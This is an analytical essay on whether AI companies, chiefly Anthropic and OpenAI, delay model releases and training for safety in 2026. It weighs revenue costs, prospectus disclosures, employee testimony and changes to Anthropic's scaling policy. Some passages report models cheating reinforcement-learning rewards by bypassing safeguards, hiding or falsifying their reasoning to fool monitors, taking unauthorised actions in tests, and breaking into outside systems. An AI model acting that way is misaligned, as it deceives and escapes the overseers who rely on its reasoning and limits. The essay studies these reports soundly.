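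Models are also delayed for many reasons besides caution, and these delays can be just as long. Elon Musk had said that xAI's Grok 3 would be ready by the end of 2024, but xAI presented it in mid-February 2025, about seven weeks late. That is longer than the minimum delay Anthropic announced for its next model. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 series, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Google went more than seven months between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, longer than any delay that Anthropic or OpenAI attributed to safety in 2026, though the gap doesn't prove that Google missed a planned date.

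Ordinary delays of this length make it hard to test a company's claim that it delayed a release out of caution. A company running seven weeks late for technical reasons can use the time for extra safety work and truthfully report it, even though that work did not cause the delay.

Meta delayed a Muse model in 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, attributed the delay to safety and security concerns, but accounts differ on whether that was the reason. His explanation is plausible because, according to KTVU, Meta had disclosed a security incident involving Muse in August. But he also had a motive to stress safety, because he was suggesting at the time that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, which is easier to argue if companies already hold back unsafe models on their own. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the original release date and the test results.

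Governments can also stop a model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the White House used export controls to shut down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The administration cited a jailbreak and wanted Anthropic to fix it before Fable returned. On the seventh day, thezvi estimated in *AI #173* that the shutdown had a little under a 50% chance of ending by 1 July. He also argued that the older Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could easily find the same software weaknesses as Fable, so withdrawing Fable achieved little.

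The shutdown cut off every customer from Anthropic's best model, but it doesn't measure Anthropic's caution, because Amodei had tried to explain to officials why he thought it was unnecessary. Counting every day a model was unavailable would credit Anthropic with a delay it opposed. OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, made at the government's request, is a mixed case.

### Checking a pause from outside

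Outsiders can usually confirm that a company announced a pause, but seldom when it started, how long it lasted or what the company would have done without it.

| Case | What stopped | Length | Stated reason | Source | What outsiders could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Release of the full model | Nine months | Misuse | Tech Trenches | Both release dates |
| First Claude (Anthropic, 2022) | General release | Up to a year | Safety research first | Anthropic | Only the eventual release |
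| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025) | General release | Almost a week of tests | Biological weapons | Infobae | Nothing at the time |
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic, 2026) | General release | February to June | Too dangerous for the public | Tech Trenches | The restricted period from April |
| Models for release (OpenAI, summer 2026) | RL training | Two weeks | Security and monitoring | OpenAI | Not the dates |
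| Largest RL run (OpenAI, 2026) | RL training | Until 28 August | The same, plus evidence of alignment | OpenAI | Not the dates |
| Unreleased models (Anthropic, summer 2026) | Some training | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions in tests | Nolan | Nothing until it was over |
| Frontier models (OpenAI, September 2026) | RL training and internal use | 11 days | Security | The Tribune | The announcement, not the restart |
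| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | General release | No return date | Unauthorised behaviour | KTVU | That it did not come out |
| Next model (Anthropic, 2026) | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Security and alignment | WPXI | An earlier mention in the prospectus |
| New frontier models (Anthropic, 2026) | General release | Until filters improve | Misuse | Johnson | Not which models |
| 14-day rule (Anthropic, 2026) | Use in capability research | 14 days per model | Keeping people involved | Scripps News | Nothing yet |
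| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (US government, 2026) | All access | At least a week | Jailbreak | thezvi | The loss of access |

The objection that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining also applies to the day pretraining starts. As Tech Trenches adds, Anthropic decides for itself when its security and alignment work is good enough to continue. The 14-day rule has the same problem, because Anthropic decides which research counts as capability research and which is exempt as safety research. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge this, but he did not say that anyone records which jobs use a new model or checks that the company waits.

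The best answer to the objection is the prospectus for Anthropic's stock listing, filed on 26 October. In it, Anthropic said it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect the weights better against theft. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. Anthropic also disclosed the decision before pretraining was originally due to start in November, so it cannot have made up the safety reason after missing that date.

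The prospectus is good evidence that Anthropic delayed for security reasons, but weaker evidence of how much of the delay was for the public's sake. Anthropic might already have known in October that it would not be ready to start in November. Tech Trenches reports that the prospectus mentions protection against theft, while Amodei's essay adds alignment. A model's weights are among a developer's most valuable property, so even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might wait a month to protect them.

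OpenAI ended its September training pause on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, a rival or regulator relying on public statements would have thought that training was still paused. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had meanwhile found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

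A pause that ends when a company meets a safety standard is harder to check than one of fixed length. Anyone with access to the training logs can confirm that a six-week pause took place, but judging whether a model is well enough aligned takes expertise and much deeper access. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing should mean taking as long as it takes to meet reasonable standards. This makes sense as safety policy, since a company gains nothing by waiting six weeks if the work takes three.

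Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pacing, and compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. METR was inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, when the company must have been discussing the pretraining delay. METR's best-known finding from that visit is about how fast the models were improving, so it does not confirm the delay.

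An evaluator could confirm fairly easily that a company had postponed a training run. A planned run leaves records, such as computer reservations and staff schedules, that predate any decision to postpone it. A company could also tell its evaluators in advance when each run is due to start, without telling competitors. The evaluators could then report how long the run was delayed and whether technical problems would have delayed it anyway.

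## Revenue, customers and the cost of delay

A company that postpones a model gives up whatever customers would have paid for it in the meantime. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued in a June 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026) that even short delays are expensive. A frontier model costs an enormous amount to train, and its developer recovers much of that cost in the first few months after release. Then rivals catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay uses up part of the most profitable period.

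Ball was objecting to government limits on who could use new models, but his argument applies just as well to delays that a company chooses. He later joined OpenAI, which has a direct interest in the question. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) shows him working there by November.

Suppose a new model brings in $500 million a week more than the company's older models for 12 weeks, until a rival matches it. It then brings in $100 million a week more for another 8 weeks, until its replacement arrives, for a total of $6.8 billion. If the company releases the model four weeks late and nothing else changes, it loses four of the $500 million weeks, or $2 billion. If the rival is also four weeks late, the company keeps all 12 of those weeks and loses four of the $100 million weeks, or $400 million. A cautious company therefore has a strong commercial reason to ask for rules that apply to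 every company.

Some evidence supports Ball's account. The top model on Epoch's index has typically held first place for about seven weeks, and both Anthropic and OpenAI cut prices in 2026 as they competed for customers. But customers don't leave as soon as a better model appears. Anthropic trailed OpenAI on the public index for nearly all of the first half of 2026, while its revenue more than doubled from one quarter to the next. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that its net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. A business that has built its software around Claude may well wait a few weeks for the next version, in which case the delay costs Anthropic less than in the example.

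### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus, a US filing called an S-1, on 26 October 2026. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, explains in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that approved disclosures limit a company's liability for fraud if disaster strikes. Companies therefore have good reason to list every conceivable risk, and a warning that something "could" happen is weak evidence that the company expects it. The filing's account of how Anthropic makes money is more useful.

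*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft filing in which Anthropic said that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue. The company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". If this is right, delaying one model would hurt Anthropic's business less than slowing the whole series.

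Anthropic also relies on its own models to build the next ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this "closing the loop" to be the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals without it. In an amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September, and that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

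What an AI company loses through caution depends on whether it restricts customers' access to a model or its own researchers' use of it. If Anthropic withholds a model from customers but lets its researchers use it, the company loses sales but keeps much of the benefit to its next model. If it sells the model but limits internal use, it keeps the sales but loses much of that benefit.

Heavy internal use also brings risks that could force a delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", so a misaligned model could undermine that work. Anthropic also acknowledged that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

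Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, according to Tech Trenches. Pauses in training could also delay revenue and leave the company behind its rivals, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. These statements contradict the claim that safety always pays for itself, even though Anthropic has the most to gain from that claim.

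How much Anthropic spends on safety is harder to establish. In the draft, it described the work as "resource-intensive" but gave no total. Wang and Soni note that it had separately disclosed that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. This is close to the 5% in Gan's model, but the model's figure is a share of all computing power, including what serves customers. Anthropic's share would be lower if measured that way, and a single week may not be typical.

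Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He took it to mean that the company would accept embedded evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. That reading now looks too strong, because the filing already mentioned the delay to pretraining, and five weeks later Amodei announced further measures that Anthropic was taking alone.

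Releasing a model too early can also be expensive. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a warning that Anthropic might have to withdraw, retrain or modify models already in use "at significant expense". This gives a company a self-interested reason to test for longer. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic said that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. This risk gives Anthropic less reason to test for longer, because its own testing would not protect it from a rival's accident.

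Anthropic also argues that it needs more powerful models to make AI safer, which The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* calls a paradox. The argument implies that revenue and speed support safety research, so a long delay would harm safety as well as the business. It is also a very convenient argument for a company raising money to build more powerful models.

### Revenue during the holds

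In February 2026, Anthropic's revenue run rate was roughly $14 billion, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. By May it was $47 billion, a figure Quartz (2026) attributes to the company. Throughout those months, Anthropic withheld its strongest model, Mythos, from the general public.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating result | Public access to Mythos |
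| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–March | About $4.7 billion | – | – | Held back from February |
| April–June | $11.56 billion | More than 140% | $974 million profit | Held back until 9 June, then on sale as Fable 5 until the government shutdown |
| July–September | $16.96 billion | 47% | $567 million loss | On sale as Fable 5 once the restrictions ended |

Anthropic's revenue grew fastest in the quarter when it withheld Mythos for longest, and growth slowed once the model was on sale. Anthropic was also selling several other new models, and businesses were buying far more AI, so this pattern does not show that withholding its best product made the company grow. The cost of the hold is the difference between what Anthropic earned and what it would have earned with Mythos on sale, and the second amount is unknown.

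If the run rate rose smoothly from mid-February to late May, Anthropic's revenue in that period was about $8 billion to $9 billion. Holding back Mythos cost the company more than $800 million over those weeks if a release would have increased sales by 10%, and about $2.5 billion if it would have increased them by 30%. Either figure is compatible with Anthropic's reported growth.

The revenue Anthropic lost by delaying Mythos could also have been small. Particle News reports that customer demand had strained Anthropic's supply of computing power, which led it to secure more from Amazon, Google and Broadcom. A company that can't serve all its existing customers gains less from a new product, since requests to Mythos would have displaced requests to other models. Anthropic could still have charged more for the same chips, so the shortage would have reduced the revenue lost to a delay but not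 eliminated it.

The government's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June offers a better way to estimate the value of a model. Anthropic did not choose the date, so the timing had nothing to do with weak demand or an unfinished product. Weekly sales before, during and after the shutdown would show how much less customers spent when the best model was unavailable. Quarterly revenue is too coarse for this. Even weekly sales might understate the cost of a longer absence, because customers who expect a model to return soon have little reason to switch. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus gave the shutdown as an example of government action that could hurt its business.

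OpenAI's figures are less certain. Press reports put its run rate at over $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios put it at nearly $70 billion on 29 September, citing unnamed sources. But in mid-October, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reported about $50 billion.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after delaying parts of its development and release by several weeks. If Astra caused the entire increase in OpenAI's revenue run rate to $70 billion, each week of delay cost about $580 million in revenue. If the run rate rose only to $50 billion, each week cost about $190 million. Both estimates are probably too high, because OpenAI would have grown somewhat without Astra and because neither estimate subtracts the cost of running the model.

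A company can make expensive decisions on principle and still release models as often as its rivals do. Replying to a critic, Amodei listed decisions that he said had been expensive for Anthropic, including delaying Mythos, applying strict filters on biology, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the costs were substantial, though he thinks other legitimate considerations forced some of the decisions. Only the Mythos decision held back a finished model.

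### The slower third quarter

Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third. Growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms, so the larger base explains only part of the slowdown.

Mowshowitz suggests several causes: demand may dip in summer, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, Fable had problems with data retention, and people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. The dates don't all fit well. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 came out in April and May, in the quarter when revenue grew fastest, and Astra arrived with only four weeks of the third quarter left. Dissatisfaction in the spring might still have reduced spending in the summer, particularly if customers needed time to switch suppliers.

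A programmer writing in Tech Trenches found that Opus 4.6 stopped following instructions within weeks, and went back to Opus 4.5. In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool, and kept it lower for about five weeks. The programmer avoided Anthropic's newest model for most of the year. This is one customer's experience, but it shows a weakness in counting launches, because releasing models faster brings in more money only if customers prefer the new ones.

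Of these explanations, the data rules have the clearest connection to safety. Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept every Fable 5 prompt and answer for 30 days, even for businesses that had contracts for zero retention. The day after the launch, Microsoft told its employees not to use the model for work. Mentat is a small site and not a strong source, though Mowshowitz confirms that Anthropic discussed Fable's data retention in the S-1. Mentat accepts that there was a safety case for keeping the data.

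The retention rule did not delay the model, but it may have reduced sales, possibly by a lot. The New Republic reports that two clients, which observers generally take to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. When customers are that large, one company's objection to a safeguard could noticeably change quarterly results. But Microsoft had other reasons to spend less on Claude.

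Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that Microsoft and Meta had both expanded their use of in-house AI tools. Anthropic faced competition from cheaper Chinese models and had cut its own prices. It had also reduced its income from distillation, in which developers train their systems on a stronger model's answers. Distillation had brought in 5% to 7% of revenue. The lost distillation income can explain only a small part of the slowdown, because even if that share applied to the second quarter and all of it vanished in the third, the rest of Anthropic's revenue would have grown by only 54% to 58%.

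Anthropic's summer pause in training is also unlikely to explain much of it, because a model earns nothing until it is released. The simultaneous halt to new product features could have had a quicker effect. If the training pause cost Anthropic money, most of the loss would appear in later quarters, when it would be hard to separate from the effects of other changes.

The profit figures are also hard to interpret. In October Anthropic told investors that its adjusted operating margin was more than 11% in the third quarter, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*, but the amended filing shows an operating loss of $567 million for that quarter. Companies decide which costs to leave out of adjusted profit, and Mint's *Anthropic says it is profitable* notes that Anthropic had not explained its method. Mint adds that Anthropic has historically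 counted the full value of sales through cloud partners as revenue, although the partners keep part of the money. A rival with the same sales would report less revenue if it counted only its own share.

The slowdown may have been short, as may any damage from the retention rule or the disliked models. PYMNTS reported in October that investors had cut their year-end forecasts for Anthropic to about $74 billion, but Parekh put its run rate at $81 billion by late November. Mowshowitz had expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

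### Whether customers pay for safety

Anthropic told investors that it believed building reliable, trustworthy and secure systems was a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it". It also said that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. These statements are compatible, since the company can hope that future customers will reward this work without yet knowing whether they will.

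People who argue that safety work helps AI companies win customers usually point to business buyers. *Meet the father of Claude*, a profile by the investment firm Inter Capital, claims that Anthropic's governance and regular safety publications help it in regulated industries. But the profile lists coding first among the reasons customers choose Claude, and puts Anthropic's share of business coding work at 42% to 54%, compared with about 21% for OpenAI. Investment firms have an interest in finding a lasting advantage in a company about to sell shares, so their claims about why customers buy are weak evidence.

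The consultancy Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites surveys in which AI buyers reported continuing problems with reliability and security. A survey that counted these concerns as "safety" would make demand for catastrophe prevention look much stronger than it is.

There is little independent evidence on what buyers would give up for safety. A useful survey would ask them to choose between models that differ in price, capability and particular safeguards, because almost everyone will say that safety matters when they don't have to trade anything for it. Records of what customers did when a safeguard changed would be even better.

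The reactions to Fable are closer to that second kind of evidence, and they are mostly unfavourable. Customers objected to the retention rule and to the filters that interrupted legitimate work. This evidence is biased, because businesses that leave over a safeguard tend to complain, while those that stay because they trust Anthropic have no reason to say so. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, up from about 950, but this growth isn't clear evidence that a reputation for safety attracts customers, because a good programming tool or a booming market would also produce it.

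Refusing a customer can affect sales to others. Nolan reports that after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk, the company warned investors that other customers might delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. A federal designation gives cautious purchasing departments a concrete reason to hesitate, even if some buyers admired the refusal.

Holding back a model might also advertise it. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathizes with cynics who see Anthropic's warnings around its releases, including the one about Mythos, as marketing. If the warning convinced businesses that the model was exceptionally powerful, Anthropic recovered some of the cost of the hold when Fable launched. Sales figures can't test this, because a very capable model would also have sold well without the warning.

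Anthropic has also argued that the threat of delay makes it do safety work sooner. Under its 2025 policy, it could not release certain models until it had suitable safeguards, so it would lose customers if the safeguards were late. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* reported this argument when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4. The argument makes sense if the company can't change the policy. But TIME pointed out that Anthropic could change it at will and judged its own compliance, in which case the same financial pressure also gives it a reason to weaken the policy.

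That pressure has grown with Anthropic's revenue. In May 2025 the company's annual run rate was just over $2 billion, or about $40 million a week. It is now $81 billion, or about $1.6 billion a week. A blocked release would put only part of that revenue at risk, since older models would keep selling. But if the share at risk were the same as in 2025, a week's delay would cost about 40 times as much as it would have then.

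### Investors and the announced delay

After Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September 2026, some observers speculated that Anthropic's bankers would lower its valuation or postpone its stock listing. Altman said safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment to go public". Brad Gerstner, whose firm had co-led Anthropic's latest funding round, replied that the market knew how to price risk.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. Parekh's valuation later that month was about $1.2 trillion, far below the $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion that some investors had considered fair in October. The shortfall can't be attributed to caution, because investors had meanwhile learned about the slower growth and the third-quarter operating loss, and some worried about falling prices.

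Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see the delay as a cost, but acknowledges that the index buying makes it impossible to say how much of the rise came from the announcement. Without that buying, the price might have risen less or even fallen.

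Investors had known about the delay since the prospectus came out in October, so the share price should already have reflected most of the cost. The hold on new releases was a fresh reason to expect lower sales. Amodei's proposed law could have had the opposite effect, because Anthropic's rivals would have to wait too if it passed.

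## Testimony from inside the companies and changes to their safety policies

If delay costs companies as much as they tell their investors, the wish to avoid it may be making them less careful. Outsiders can't tell from release dates whether a company skipped a precaution or never needed it. Staff who watched the decision know more. Changes to a company's safety rules are also evidence, since anyone can compare the old version with the new one.

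### Jan Leike and OpenAI's promise of computing power

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never received close to the 20% share OpenAI had promised, and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

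Leike may have been biased, since most research leaders think their own project deserves more resources, and he joined Anthropic, a competitor, within weeks. But these objections apply mainly to his opinion of OpenAI's culture. The shortfall in computing power is a factual claim about a specific amount that OpenAI promised. Other people confirmed the shortfall, and OpenAI dissolved the team. This is good evidence that safety research can lose out when teams compete for the same chips, but it doesn't establish that any product came out sooner as a result.

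Other former employees had a strong reason to say nothing, because until the press reported it that month, OpenAI's exit agreements meant they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Where such clauses exist, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that staff are content. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes a promise not to use such clauses to stop staff raising safety concerns.

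OpenAI has since moved resources towards safety, started requiring a safety review before a model is used internally, and signed agreements with outside evaluators. These steps mostly came in the second half of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. They are rules about when work may go ahead, so they don't show whether alignment researchers now get the computing power they ask for.

### Employees' warnings in 2026

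In July 2026, employees of AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. Employees risk little by signing a letter their employer supports, so the letter is poor evidence of a conflict between staff and executives. It is also hard to link the endorsements to the companies' later behaviour, because the pauses that summer followed security incidents that would probably have caused them anyway.

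Mills (2026), in the November report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models.

The sources gave two technical reasons. First, more capable models get better at earning rewards in reinforcement learning by cheating, which can include bypassing their safeguards. Second, researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced internal models now sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version that satisfies whoever is monitoring them.

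Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. This is a prediction about models that had not come out, and the article doesn't describe a launch that went ahead over staff objections. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to its delayed pretraining. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the report named none of the employees and included no executive's answer to the specific charge about profits.

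Two dozen people are probably well under 1% of the two companies' staff, and some may not work there, since Mills also spoke to outsiders. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. So the article can't show how common these views are. It is better evidence that the debate exists, because so many people described it and neither company denied it.

Insiders may also know more than the public. Parekh calculates that one research run at Anthropic produced 31 million tokens (words or parts of words) in about 36 hours. That is roughly ten times what a customer could get in that time from a fully used $200-a-month plan, and the run used a model nobody could buy. People who work like this will see dangerous behaviour before the public does, but they may also overestimate how soon it will matter to ordinary users, who have weaker models and far less computing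 power.

Employees who own shares in their company can lose money by speaking up. IBTimes UK notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offer price for the first time on the day of Mills's report, in premarket trading. The report may not have caused the fall, but staff with most of their savings in Anthropic shares would have noticed it.

Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back new frontier models. This fits the claim that employees doubted whether the models were ready. But he said the reason was the quality of the misuse classifiers, while Mills's sources were worried about controlling the models themselves. Better classifiers would remove the stated obstacle to release without addressing the employees' main concern.

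One option under debate was to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The company's release record would then look extremely cautious, but it could still use its best models to build the next ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Employees who want training to stop are asking the company to give up much more than those who want releases to stop.

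### Anthropic's original pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023. In it, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Each higher level required stronger protection against theft and misuse.

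Anthropic promised in its safety policy to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an Anthropic statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic also said that it would not treat a dangerous model as acceptable just because rivals had them, since that could start a race to the bottom.

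The promise had an exception from the beginning. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how that exception changed. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection, provided it also pressed the US government to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still introduced the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

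### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps its existing ASL-3 protections unconditionally. Protection against theft by governments, which the old policy required at higher levels, is now a recommendation for the industry.

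Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, which depend on its competitors. The promises cover only "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has such a model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
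| Every rival with such a model has strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| One rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close race in which some rival is careless | No commitment to delay |

The last row is my inference from the other three, and it describes the situation people worry about most.

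The industry of late 2026 is more like a race between two evenly matched companies and a less careful third than like either situation in which Anthropic must delay.

Two new documents are meant to make up for the lost pledge. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but is not bound to meet. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it decided to continue.

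### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's central argument is that if one developer pauses and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Formal models of racing explore the same argument. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

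Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 adds that its thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial didn't clearly show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A pause based on such uncertain evidence would probably not have persuaded rivals or governments to follow.

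Holden Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he led the policy's rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. By his account, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He believed the company could meet the matching security requirements in that time only by pausing, potentially for years, or by slowing down about as much. He says staff therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not reached those thresholds. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

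This is direct testimony, from someone defending the company, that the prospect of delay was influencing its risk assessments. It supports the view that wanting to move fast can weaken caution even when nobody breaks a rule. Karnofsky's solution was to remove the penalty for admitting danger. That should make the assessments more honest, but it also means that an alarming assessment leads to less action.

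Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked well where its goals were difficult but achievable. Researchers prioritised Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy required resistance to jailbreaks, and dozens of smaller decisions across the company followed from the same goal. He is unsure whether that goal deserved so much effort, and suspects that the focus on preventing weight theft drew attention away from ordinary security. He expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to motivate staff nearly as well as the threat of a pause did, though nobody has tested this.

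Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would break. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and mostly decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest commitments it could have added with little burden, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

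### The timing of policy changes

The clearest sign that competition may have eroded caution at Anthropic is that it loosened its safety rules shortly before a launch in spring 2025. On 31 March it dropped a 2023 promise to define its ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model. On 14 May it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee determined to steal a model. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections.

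Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that people seeking weapons were more likely to get help through a jailbreak. This may well be correct. But Karnofsky writes that protecting against sophisticated insiders was unrealistic in the time available, so a strict reading of the earlier standard would have required delaying the launch.

Timing alone is weak evidence, because Anthropic releases models so often that almost any policy change comes shortly before a launch. For example, Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons two weeks before it released Fable 5. It said the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind, which could be true of a stricter or a looser rule. The 2025 changes are stronger evidence because they concerned the standard that Opus 4 was about to trigger.

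The end of the pause pledge fits the pattern less well. Opus 4.6 had narrowed the gap with OpenAI that month, and Karnofsky's year of lobbying makes a sudden reaction unlikely. But the old rules were about to become harder to comply with. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could automate the work of a junior researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Version 3.0 removed the threshold, although Anthropic had already published a report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6.

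Anthropic kept the higher threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In November 2026 it told investors that it might imminently meet its own definition of that threshold. Under the old policy, as Karnofsky understood it, crossing the threshold would have required defences against state-backed attackers or a long pause. Anthropic had removed that requirement just over eight months earlier. The change may not have affected what Anthropic did, since it could have used the old policy's exception instead, but a company that planned to keep its pledge would have faced a very costly decision that winter.

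### Written policy and actual delays

Anthropic's known delays don't match the strictness of its written policy. While the pledge was in force, the best-documented safety delay was about a week, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The much longer delays of 2026, including those to Mythos and to the next model's pretraining, came almost entirely after Anthropic had dropped the pledge.

Anthropic probably became more cautious because its models had become more dangerous, and some had broken into other organisations' systems, rather than because it gave up a promise to be cautious. In April 2026 it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, and by July its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. Karnofsky had doubted that a policy like this would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. So far he has been right about the policy, since these delays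 were decided outside it, though whether six weeks counts as significant is a matter of judgement.

A written promise still matters to outsiders because it lets them predict a delay and complain if it doesn't happen. Without one, a company can stop pausing whenever it chooses. However, the strength of Anthropic's policy was a poor guide to its caution in 2026, when delays increased even though the policy had become weaker.

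### Whether Anthropic hurries or restrains its rivals

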